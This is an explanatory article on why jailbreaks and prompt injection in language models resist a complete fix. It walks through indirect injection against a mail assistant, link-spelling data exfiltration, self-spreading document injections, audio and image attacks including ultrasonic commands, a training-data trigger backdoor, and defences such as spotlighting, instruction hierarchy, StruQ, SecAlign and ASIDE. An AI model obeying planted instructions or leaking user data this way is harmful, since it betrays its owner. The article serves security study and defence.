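# Why language models gain new weaknesses as they gain abilities, and whether jailbreaks and prompt injection can ever be fully fixed

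## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the meaning of a final patch

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one small piece at a time. Companies build chatbots, search tools, coding assistants and office software on these models, and train the models to decline some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Two ways of making these systems misbehave have become notorious since 2022, and both work purely through the model's input. In a jailbreak, a user words an input to get the model to produce something its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model treats untrusted text, often from a web page or a stranger's email, as an instruction. Developers have fixed many specific weaknesses of both kinds. Whether anyone can fix all of them permanently is disputed, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a fix.

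### How a model turns its context into an answer

In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) gives the example of an assistant that reads its owner's mail and can send mail in her name. He pointed to a working prototype that Justin Alvey had built for his own phone. It searched Alvey's inbox and sent the replies he dictated.

Suppose the owner asks which messages need an answer today. The software around the model assembles one long text. It starts with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools, which here search, read and send mail. The owner's question comes next, and the text of the messages is added later. Together these make up the context, which is everything the model reads before it produces its next token.

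The software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The model uses that sequence to compute P(next token | all tokens so far), a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and the calculation starts over. Markers in the sequence show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool, but the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them in the same calculation as all the others.

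Tool use relies on the same mechanism. The model produces tokens in an agreed format that stand for "search for unread mail", the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. An agent is a model that calls tools in this loop over several steps on a user's behalf.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual training sequence. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a vast amount of internet text. People then write ideal answers for it to imitate. After that, they compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the chat model towards answers with a high predicted score. Refusal training applies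 this same procedure to requests where the preferred answer is "no". It makes the opening words of a refusal very likely after a dangerous request, but it doesn't add a separate rule that runs before the model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can try to recover the abilities this training was meant to curb.

Many developers therefore add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. In the mail assistant, one classifier might scan each incoming message before the main model reads it, and another might scan each outgoing message. An attacker then has to get past a classifier as well as the main model, but the classifier is also a learned model and makes errors of its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists changes of script, formatting, word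 boundaries or language that get a request past a filter without changing its meaning.

### Who attacks whom

The owner of the mail assistant asks it to draft a convincing letter for a fraud, and it refuses. She puts the request inside a story, and the assistant writes the letter. This is a jailbreak, an attack by the user on the developer's rules. Her use of the letter may harm other people, but the assistant is working for her throughout. Early jailbreaks were similar. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) records that soon after ChatGPT's release, users were inventing scenarios in which the chatbot had no restrictions, or pretending to switch it into a "developer mode".

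Now suppose a stranger sends the owner an email containing a sentence that tells the assistant to find her password-reset messages, forward them to an outside address and delete the evidence. The owner doesn't know this and asks for a summary of the morning's mail, so the model reads the stranger's email along with the rest. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, it calls the send tool, and the stranger has used the owner's authority to attack her. This is an indirect prompt injection, called "indirect" because the instruction arrives inside content that the model reads.

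In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies the hostile text. Willison's standard example is a translation app that appends the user's text to a fixed instruction to translate into French. If the user types a request for pirate English, the app produces that instead. Overriding the app's instructions this way usually matters little, since only the attacker sees the result. If the overridden instruction forbids something, the same input is also a jailbreak, so the two categories overlap.

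On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed instructions in the text it had been told to translate instead of translating it. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in February 2023. In one of their demonstrations, hidden text on a web page steered Microsoft's Bing Chat when a user had the page open beside the chat.

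The meanings of "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" have never quite settled. Greshake and colleagues used "prompt injection" for users getting round content restrictions, which most people would now call jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues class a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. An earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy put jailbreaking under prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in his post *Adversarial Machine Learning*. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if somebody has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

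The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters in practice. In *Prompt injection*, a series of posts he has kept up since 2022, Willison (2025) imagines a company that buys an injection detector trained on jailbreaks. The detector blocks a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a bedtime story, but lets through a polite request to forward the latest sales figures, because forwarding sales figures isn't forbidden. A checker can often recognize a jailbreak by what is being requested. An injection can be an ordinary request from the wrong person, so its wording alone provides very little evidence of an attack.

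### What an attacker can reach

A system's attack surface is every place where an attacker can put input into it, plus everything the attacker can reach from there. For the mail assistant, the entry points are the body, subject line and attachments of any message, and any web page the assistant opens by following a link. Greshake and colleagues add that an attacker's website can insert hostile text into a passage the user copies, which she then pastes into the assistant herself. From these entry points, an attacker can reach every message in the mailbox, write in the owner's name and use those password-reset messages to get into most of her other accounts.

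A surface like this can grow by more channels, more authority or more understanding, and it helps to keep them apart.

Each kind of input an assistant accepts, called a modality, gives attackers another way in. If the developer lets the assistant open photographs or listen to voicemail, those can carry instructions too. As early as 2023, Greshake and colleagues built an example with the instruction hidden in an image.

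Giving a model more authority doesn't change the ways it can be attacked, but it makes a successful attack more valuable. A sentence planted in an email can cause an assistant that only summarises mail to mislead its owner. If the assistant can also send mail, the same sentence can cause it to send the owner's private information to an attacker. Natanzi and Tang illustrate the general point with a string of text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent allowed to write to a database.

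Better understanding can create new weaknesses even when the developer adds no channel or tool and only swaps in a better model. The new model can follow an instruction in an obscure language or a simple code that its predecessor couldn't understand. It also needs less guidance. Greshake and colleagues noticed that an attacker might only have to state a goal and could leave the details to the model. The same skill may also help a model recognise an attack, so whether better understanding makes it more or less vulnerable overall has to be measured.

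A developer can use ordinary software to remove a channel or withhold a tool, but removing the model's understanding would make the assistant worse.

### Measuring an attack

The difficulty of an attack depends partly on what the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the system, including the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. She can calculate how each small change to an input shifts the output, and use a computer to search for an attack that works. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs. Many cases fall in between. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it and can also retrain it until it stops refusing, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary.

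A stranger who attacks a mail assistant by email starts with less information than an ordinary black-box user, because she sees no output unless the attack works. But if the assistant is a commercial product, she can subscribe to it and test her attacks on her own mailbox.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that an attack achieves. It means little without the number of attempts allowed. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, or 63% for a hundred attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but a defence that stops 99% of them is still clearly inadequate against a persistent attacker who automates them, which is why Willison says that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

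A count of zero also needs careful interpretation. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge similar to the running example. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. After about 6,000 attempts, nobody had succeeded. If those emails had been independent draws from one fixed pool of attacks, zero successes would imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about one in 2,000. That is a good result, and it would have surprised most people in 2023. But real attacks don't come from a fixed pool, and Willison thought the training had made such attacks much harder without guaranteeing that a more sophisticated one would fail.

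An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. Natanzi and Tang describe a similar adversary, who submits many queries and uses the responses to improve the attack. Testing a defence against a list of old attacks gives very little evidence of how well it would resist either adversary.

The breadth of a jailbreak also matters. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Its inventor doesn't need to find a new trick for each question, and the technique can spread to people who could never have found it themselves. Vassilev and colleagues mention an extreme form, in which an attacker tampers with the training data so that a particular word unlocks the model whenever it appears in a prompt.

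### Three meanings of "patch"

When a company says it has fixed a jailbreak or prompt injection vulnerability, it may mean that it has blocked one known attack, eliminated a whole class of attacks, or reduced the remaining risk to a tolerable level. People misunderstand each other because they use "fixed" for all three.

Companies routinely block known attacks. Anthropic's Claude chatbot has a tool for fetching web pages, and attackers could use planted instructions to make it send out private data inside a web address. To prevent this, Anthropic let the tool visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, along with links on pages it had already fetched. Willison recounted in July 2026 that Ayush Paul got around this restriction by building a site of nested links, one per letter, and having the chatbot spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which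 links to follow. Anthropic closed that route by stopping the tool from following links on fetched pages, but Claude can still read a hostile page.

Eliminating a whole class of attacks is a much stronger claim. Software security has examples, such as SQL injection, which programmers can avoid entirely by building their database queries in the recommended way. Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other attacks, but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. New examples are still appearing four years later. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy those instructions into the next document it helped write, which could then infect another. Microsoft had 144 days to respond before Måløy published, and according to Willison no mitigation yet covers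 the full class.

The clearest progress has been in lowering the risk. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. Auto mode replaces many of the agent's permission prompts with an automatic check. In a study that Anthropic published, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command in the middle of a session, and 13.6% of them refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands and let the other 11% through. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agent can access, since a failure rate that is acceptable in a translation app could be reckless in an agent with access to a mailbox. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk, saying that it varies too much with the application.

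The dispute over a final patch is about whether a whole class of attacks can be eliminated. A final patch is a change after which no attack of that class succeeds, whoever attacks, while the system stays useful. It must therefore hold against adaptive attackers, who adjust their attacks to the defense. The requirement that the system stay useful rules out trivial solutions, such as an assistant that is immune to malicious messages because it never opens any. It also rules out less obvious ones, such as ignoring every request in an email, because an owner will sometimes want the assistant to do what an email asks, for example to send a colleague the file she requested.

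Whether prompt injection can be fully fixed also depends on which attacks the term covers. Later in August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran code that silently loaded a malicious file from it. Readers objected that this was not prompt injection in the classic sense, because the model never followed a planted instruction, and Willison agreed. A perfect fix for prompt injection in that sense would not have stopped the attack.

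One working attack is enough to refute a claim to have a final patch, but no number of failed attacks can prove the claim. That would take an argument from how the system is built. The record of broken defences shows that nobody has found a complete fix yet, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible. Even a proof of impossibility wouldn't tell us whether the next successful attack will take five minutes or five months, which may be the more pressing question for the owner of the mailbox.

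## Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

An argument from how the system is built has to start with what happens to a stranger's words once they reach the model.

### One sequence, one calculation

By the time the model runs, the owner's request and the stranger's email are parts of one list of token numbers. The model replaces each number with an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers that it looks up in a table. The table has one embedding per token, so if the owner and the stranger both write "forward", both words get the same embedding, which doesn't show who wrote them. The model also receives each token's position, but position 900 may hold the owner's words in one conversation and a stranger's in the next.

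Dozens of layers then mix these vectors. At each layer, every position computes a weight for each position up to its own and adds up what they contribute in those proportions, an operation called attention. The position that matters most is the last one, from which the model computes its next token, perhaps the start of a call to the send tool. Its update is a sum over the whole context:

update = Σ aⱼvⱼ (developer's and owner's tokens) + Σ aⱼvⱼ (the email's tokens)

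Here vⱼ is what position j contributes and aⱼ is its weight. The email's weights cannot all be zero, or the assistant could not summarise the email. The model adds the two sums into a single vector and uses that vector in the rest of its computation.

The role markers between the parts are the only explicit sign of who wrote what. Careful software can stop a stranger from typing one, but it can't make the model respect the real ones. A processor will not run code from memory that the operating system has marked as non-executable, whereas a role marker is just another token and affects the output only as far as training has adjusted the model to respond to it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train models to put higher-ranking roles first, and that ordinary chat data strengthens the habit because the assistant in those conversations nearly always obeys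 the system prompt. If software puts a stranger's text under a privileged marker by mistake, the same habit gives that text more influence.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how strongly a text's wording can override its role marker inside a model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal vectors, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only from the marker's effect on those vectors. They then took real conversations and put the user's words under the marker for tool output, which is where a command hidden in a web page would appear. In the four open-weight models they tested, the wording had more influence than the marker: the classifier still gave "user" a probability of 76–88%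 and never gave "tool" more than 20%.

The same measure predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to leak a file, using the same command each time but varying the text around it. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least like user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most like user text.

The markers may still have some effect. In a related test in the same paper, standard injections succeeded at most 2% of the time against every model but one. Ye and colleagues attribute this to models having memorised familiar attacks, and they may be right. But their classifier shows only that style and markers leave the same kind of trace, and the model could also keep a separate record of the marker that the classifier misses.

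### What a database does differently

Suppose the mailbox also has a search form that queries a database. A careless programmer pastes whatever name a visitor types into a command written in SQL, the database's language. A visitor can then make the database run her own command by typing it after the right punctuation. A parameterised query prevents this. The program first sends a template with an empty slot, and the database parses the template and determines which operation to perform. The program sends the name separately, and the name can only fill the slot. Even if the name consists entirely of SQL commands, the database just searches for a correspondent with that name.

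Early telephone switches took their commands over the same line as the caller's voice, so people could call for free using a toy whistle that happened to sound at 2,600 hertz. The telephone companies eventually moved commands to a separate channel. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) cites this history and proposes a similar fix for language models, an interface with one input for the prompt and another for the data. But behind the interface, both inputs still end up in one sequence.

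Unlike a database, which never needs to understand the name in the slot, the assistant has to understand the email, and it does so with the same calculation it uses on the owner's request. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses this difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. In SQL, he writes, an instruction is something the database engine does, and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A language model has no such division and only predicts the next token.

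### The confusable deputy

David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, because it leads security staff to expect an equally complete fix. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with authority that someone with less authority tricks into using it on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this by making the program check on whose behalf each request is made. A language model has to make that check by reading text that the attacker partly wrote, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

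He therefore advises developers to assume that some injections will succeed, to use ordinary software to limit what a compromised model can do, and to consider not using a model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. As a warning, he points out that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked only around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on SQL. Companies are now adding language models to most of their applications, and they have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

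The NCSC piece argues, but does not prove, that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection. The caution is warranted because a model may learn a distinction that nobody built into it. Models rarely confuse French and Spanish, for example, though nobody built in the difference. That example leaves open whether a learned distinction can hold up against an attacker, because nobody is working hard to write Spanish that a model will mistake for French.

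The security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, quoted by Willison (2025), were more pessimistic. They argued that no mechanism exists to mark the privileges of tokens, and that every proposed remedy creates a new vulnerability because attackers will copy the delimiters and claim priority for their own text. The way the remedies work shows that this criticism applies to only some of them.

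### Marking, training and rotating

The simplest remedy changes only the text the model receives. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions from Microsoft. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey anything between the symbols. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, to mark each word as part of the document. Encoding converts the whole document into a scheme such as base64, which represents text as letters and digits that a capable model can read directly.

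They tested all three on models from 2023, using 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo on a summarising task, delimiting cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from roughly 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its intended tasks, but didn't have that effect on GPT-4.

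Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the symbol can close the document early and write what looks like a fresh instruction. For datamarking, they suggest choosing the marker at random each time. If the marker is k characters long and there are N possible characters, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it, which quickly becomes negligible as k grows. But guessing the marker only helps an attacker who wants to pass her text off as unmarked. She can instead leave the marks alone and write something the model obeys anyway. Hines and colleagues concede that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works, and compare it to telephone signalling that used high tones on the voice line, which prevented accidental signals but not fraud.

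Developers can train the model to respond to the marks instead of explaining them in a prompt. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, did this at OpenAI with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ranked the system message above the user and the user above tool outputs. For harmless lower-ranking instructions, they took a request such as a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it across ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. For hostile instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the hostile text. Resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30% although the training data contained none, but the model also refused some innocent requests. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the method to five ranks and factors the severity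 of a violation into the training penalty.

StruQ's front end marks the boundary between prompt and data with tokens reserved for that purpose, and deletes anything in the data that would produce one, so attackers can't include these delimiters. Chen and colleagues then fine-tune the model to answer the real prompt, using examples of which about half contain a stray instruction in the data. On two small models from 2023, this reduced the success rate of every hand-written attack they tried to 2% or less. An automated search for attacks with white-box access to the model still succeeded more than half the time.

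A partly overlapping team looked for the reason. StruQ's training minimises −log p(y_w | x), where x is an input containing an injection and y_w is the wanted answer. That makes the wanted answer more likely, but with so many possible outputs it does little to make the attacker's answer less likely. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, therefore show the model both answers and train it to prefer one to the other. They define a score for any answer y,

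r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before training and β is a constant. The training then minimises −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_l is the answer that obeys the injection and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks only as the gap between the two scores widens. In one of their models, StruQ pushed the average log-probability of the unwanted answer down to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300. The strongest search-based attacks succeeded 1% and 8% of the time on the two instruction-tuned models they defended, against 27% and 45% for StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later set out to break this family of defences with attacks that exploit the model's architecture.

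All of these methods leave the embedding table alone, so the owner's "forward" and the stranger's "forward" still start out identical. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models by placing the same stray instruction sometimes in the prompt and sometimes in the data. None of the models reliably told instructions from data, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning fixed this without making the models less useful. In response, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues changed the embeddings in *ASIDE* (2025). The software rotates each data token's vector by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a), so the stranger's "forward" starts at a right angle to the owner's. The software applies this rotation outside the text, so there is nothing for an attacker to copy.

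With ordinary fine-tuning and no examples of attacks, ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points, depending on the model. The attack success rate fell from an average of 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of planted instructions, but only from 45% to 36% on a harder one, which is still high for a model that receives an unforgeable label on every word. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words the instruction embedding instead, the model obeyed them almost twice as often, so the rotation itself was reducing the attacks.

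### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim to prove that no training method can make a model reliably tell instructions from data as long as both pass through the same representations. They describe themselves as independent researchers, and their paper, dated June 2026, names no journal or conference that has reviewed it. The proof deserves checking and is short enough to check by hand.

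The proof defines security in terms of control decisions, which are model outputs such as whether to refuse, call a tool or write to memory. A model has "semantic-faithful control" if untrusted texts with the same meaning always lead to the same control decisions. Such a model may make different decisions for an email about lunch and an email asking for the sales figures, but it must make the same decisions for a request whether it is written in plain English or in base64. The proof rests on three premises.

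One claim is that untrusted text reaches the place where the model makes its control decisions. It does so through the attention sum described earlier, and this is hard to dispute for any assistant that reads email.

Another is that the model has to infer where text came from and will sometimes infer wrongly. Let P be the distribution of internal vectors that trusted text produces, and Q the distribution that untrusted text produces. The total variation distance between them is

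TV = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

summed over all possible vectors z. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no vector can come from both. The best possible guesser, shown a vector z, names whichever source makes z more probable. If both sources are equally common, the guesser is wrong with probability ½ Σ min(P(z), Q(z)). Since Σ min(P(z), Q(z)) equals 1 − TV, the error is ½(1 − TV). For TV = 0.98 that gives ½ × 0.02 = 0.01, or one mistake in a hundred. The error disappears only when TV is exactly 1.

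People can express the same request in endless ways, through paraphrase, translation, odd formatting or codes, but a developer can train a model on only finitely many of them. Good behaviour on those examples does not guarantee good behaviour on new ones unless the architecture forces it.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism working only inside the shared pipeline can guarantee semantic-faithful control, and therefore that none can perfectly prevent prompt injection. They exempt systems whose design enforces the separation between instructions and data. Their examples are separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text that meet only through a narrow interface, attention with hard masks that keep untrusted tokens out of control decisions, and outside software that authorises tool calls. They also exempt models whose tokens carry a permanent tag of origin that no user can write,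 and count ASIDE as an early example.

The premise about origin depends on P and Q overlapping. They do overlap for bare tokens, because the embedding table has one row per token. Pant and colleagues found that 62–82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts, depending on the tokenizer, also appear in users' messages. But a sensible defence would judge origin from the vectors after attention has brought in the surrounding text, and the overlap of those vectors is an assumption. To support it, Pant and colleagues compared 300 system prompts with 300 user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B, using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is larger the more two samples differ. The discrepancy rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 by layer 31.

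These figures can't settle the question. Two distributions can have a low discrepancy without sharing a single point, so the figures can't be used to infer total variation distance. The samples also differed in subject and style as well as origin. Other evidence points the other way. Zverev and colleagues trained classifiers that could reliably separate instruction tokens from data tokens after several layers, even in a model with ordinary embeddings and delimiters.

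A more basic doubt applies to carefully built systems. If a front end like StruQ's deletes every reserved marker from untrusted text, the token sequence fully records who wrote what, and a few lines of ordinary code could read that record without error. Pant and colleagues object that markers are part of the vocabulary and that an adversary can include them, but an adversary can do so only if nobody filters them out. A network could in principle carry the record forward into every vector, which would make TV equal to 1. Today's networks may well fail to do this, but the cause would be how people train them, not the architecture.

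Without the overlap, the proof rests mostly on its premise about training, which is true of anything a machine learns from examples. That premise shows that no finite set of examples can guarantee that a model is always right, but not that the model actually goes wrong somewhere. Yet the last step of the proof goes from "cannot guarantee" the same decision to the conclusion that the decisions actually differ, which doesn't follow.

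### From a wrong guess to a successful attack

Identifying where text came from is separate from not following the instructions in it. Suppose the overlap is real and the model misclassifies the origin of one vector in a hundred. An attacker doesn't necessarily gain anything, because the misclassified text may be as harmless as "see you on Tuesday". Conversely, in the ASIDE model that Zverev and colleagues examined, planted instructions sometimes worked even though a classifier could recover the origin of every test token from the first layer on.

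Semantic-faithful control is also a poor test of safety. An assistant that obeyed every stranger's email, however it was phrased, would satisfy the definition, because texts with the same meaning would always get the same treatment. Yet the definition would rule out an assistant that refused a dangerous request 99.99% of the time in English and 99.98% of the time in base64. The paper's own experiment also found an effect on the output without a safety failure. Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small open-weight models, and the untrusted text changed the length and tone of the answers but, as they acknowledge, both models still refused every time.

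Even a small error rate doesn't make a model safe from attack, because the 1% in the worked example is an average over ordinary text, and an attacker searches for the unusual text that falls in the overlap. Pant and colleagues adapt their bound to the case where the attacker chooses Q to reduce TV. They expect the error to rise towards one half, no better than a coin toss, as the attacker's resources grow, though they say they haven't proved it.

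The paper makes a sound case that training alone cannot guarantee that a model will resist prompt injection. Its case that every such model can be exploited is much weaker, and attacks on real models are better evidence for that claim.

### Instructions the owner wants followed

People often want a model to follow instructions it finds in data, although the argument so far has assumed that it never should. One example is a colleague's email requesting a file. Another is the README, a text file that comes with most software projects and explains how to install and run the program. When a programmer tells her coding agent to follow the README, the agent's job is to carry out instructions found in data from a stranger.

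Wallace and colleagues write that a model would resist injection if it never followed instructions in lower-ranking text, but that it would be much less useful. They wanted a model to follow lower-ranking instructions that agree with the higher-ranking ones and to ignore the rest. For web pages and tool outputs, however, they simplified and treated every instruction as hostile. ASIDE's designers also simplify. They assume that the system's builder has fixed in advance which inputs are data, and they do not address general-purpose assistants.

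Now suppose the README contains an instruction to install a library and another to upload the programmer's passwords to a website. She wants the agent to follow the first but not the second. Both instructions have the same author, file and label, so no record of origin can distinguish them. The agent has to work out what she meant by "do what the README says", which she probably never spelled out. It has to infer this from her request, from what such files normally contain and from what a sensible person would agree to.

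A designer could add a third label for text that the owner has authorised, but someone or something would have to decide when to apply it. If the owner has to approve each line, she saves little work compared with installing the program herself. If the model decides, the label is only as reliable as the model's judgement, and an attacker can mislead the model by making the password upload look like a routine step. Hines and colleagues describe a similar failure with no attacker, in which a document contains instructions meant for its human readers and an overeager model carries them out, though its owner didn't want it to.

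A perfect architectural separation of instructions from data would still be worth having. It would end impersonation, because a web page could no longer pass for the owner by sounding like her. For narrow jobs such as translation, where the model should never follow instructions in the text, it might come close to a permanent fix for prompt injection. A stranger could still mislead the assistant with false claims in an email, but could not give it orders.

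For an open-ended agent, labeling a line as README text would add no information, because the line's source was never in doubt. A stricter design could keep untrusted text from influencing control decisions, through hard masks or software outside the model. But an assistant built that way couldn't respond to an email about an invoice due today by paying it, and many people want an assistant precisely to read their email and act on it.

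## How images and audio add ways to attack

Once the mail assistant can open photographs and play voicemail, attackers can put a readable or audible instruction into a picture or recording, which takes no skill. Refusal training and text filters may cover such an instruction less well than one in an email. Attackers can also compute a perturbation, a small change to the pixels or the sound wave that changes the model's output and is often imperceptible to people. This takes some mathematics and, usually, a copy of the model's weights.

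### From pixels to vectors

A language model works only on vectors, so a photograph must first be converted into them. In the usual design, an encoder, a separate network trained on images, turns the pixels into vectors, and a small connecting network adjusts these to fit among the embeddings of ordinary text. In MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 positions in the context. The model's layers then process the picture's vectors together with those of the text.

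A text token can only give the model one of the vectors in its embedding table. An image can give it vectors that lie between those of two words, or far from all of them, and training on text alone doesn't expose the model to these. Some audio models also take in continuous vectors, others round each stretch of sound to the nearest entry in a fixed list of audio tokens, and a few do both.

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) trace many attacks to this construction. Developers often use a ready-made encoder, which brings weaknesses that researchers had already found in image and speech recognisers. The stage that combines the inputs can then give a manipulated picture more weight than the text beside it. Of the 65 works whose experiments the survey tabulates, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. Just 4 target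 video specifically, so the scarcity of reported video attacks is weak evidence that video is safe.

### Requests in pictures and speech

*Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models would refuse a request as a picture or a recording if they refused it as text. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security, so they have an interest in alarming results, but their design is simple enough to judge. They turned 190 typed requests into 570 images and 1,140 recordings, which works out to three image versions and six audio versions of each request. One kind of image showed the request as a list, another spread the forbidden word over several small pictures, and a third held only the incriminating phrase, with a gap in the typed text where it belonged. The recordings used synthetic speech, either plain or with a change such as an echo or a different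 pitch. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged the answers.

The largest failures came on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. These requests rarely worked when typed. They succeeded 75% of the time against Meta's Llama 4 models when presented as a list in a picture, and splitting the keyword raised that to as much as 89%. Requests in plain speech succeeded 25% of the time against the audio version of GPT-4o and 19% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding an echo raised the rate to 74% for GPT-4o's audio version, and requests with an echo succeeded 75% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

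The plain-speech figures best isolate the effect of audio, because the only change is that a voice reads the words. They show a real gap, but a much smaller one than the headline numbers. An echo doesn't change what a request means, and the models evidently still understood it, so their refusals must depend partly on how the request sounds. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training on text hasn't carried over to sound. That is plausible, although some of the effect may come from varying the input, which also helps attackers with text.

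The paper overstates its results in places. It contrasts a 0% success rate for typed requests with 74% for audio as if both came from one model, but the first figure appears to be for GPT-4o and the second for a separate audio preview of it. It also claims that its best attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time on these dangerous subjects across all models, but it reports a peak of 17–24% for image attacks on GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V. On more general harmful requests, most of the altered recordings succeeded less than 10% of the time. These uneven results suggest patchy training, which a developer could extend to more subjects and kinds of recording.

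The speaker in these tests is the user, so the attacks are jailbreaks. People who have no account and don't know the owner's email address can also attack through sound. In *Piggybacking on Perception* (July 2026), Liu, Li and colleagues played an attacker's spoken instruction at the same time as the user's. The attacker, who knew nothing about the model's internals, used ten methods to make the instruction hard for people to notice or understand, such as speeding it up, translating it into a foreign language or moving it to frequencies above human hearing.

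Eleven voice agents tested in a simulated environment followed the attacker's instruction 49% of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time. Whispered instructions worked in 6% of trials, while one of the ultrasonic methods worked in 82%. Agents carried out the user's own instruction correctly 76% of the time without an attack, but 25% of the time with one. A second model helped label the outcomes. Liu and colleagues warn that a sandbox result doesn't prove that every real product would perform the same action.

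Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%. But it completed only 42% of ordinary instructions when it wasn't under attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks may have failed mainly because the model couldn't interpret the attacker's instructions.

Role markers, despite their weaknesses, can show where a stranger's email begins and ends. A microphone records the owner's voice and the stranger's as one sound wave, so there is no boundary to mark. Liu and colleagues built a defence that tries to separate the speakers. It splits the recording into individual voices, checks whether they belong to the same person, and blocks the input if a second speaker says something that could be a command. The success rate of attacks using high-frequency sound fell from 71% to 2%, but the rate for foreign-language attacks fell only from 72% to 29%. The defence wrongly blocked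 at most 1.5% of harmless instructions in parks, buses and streets, but 35% in a small meeting room with several people talking. It is also less reliable against an attacker who replays or clones the owner's voice.

### Why continuous inputs are easier to search

None of these attacks required the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights can use a program to search for a picture that works. She chooses a score, such as the log-probability that the model begins its answer with a particular harmful sentence. The program computes the gradient of that score, which lists the rate at which the score changes as each value in the picture increases. It then moves every value slightly in the direction that raises the score, computes a new gradient and repeats, often hundreds or thousands of times.

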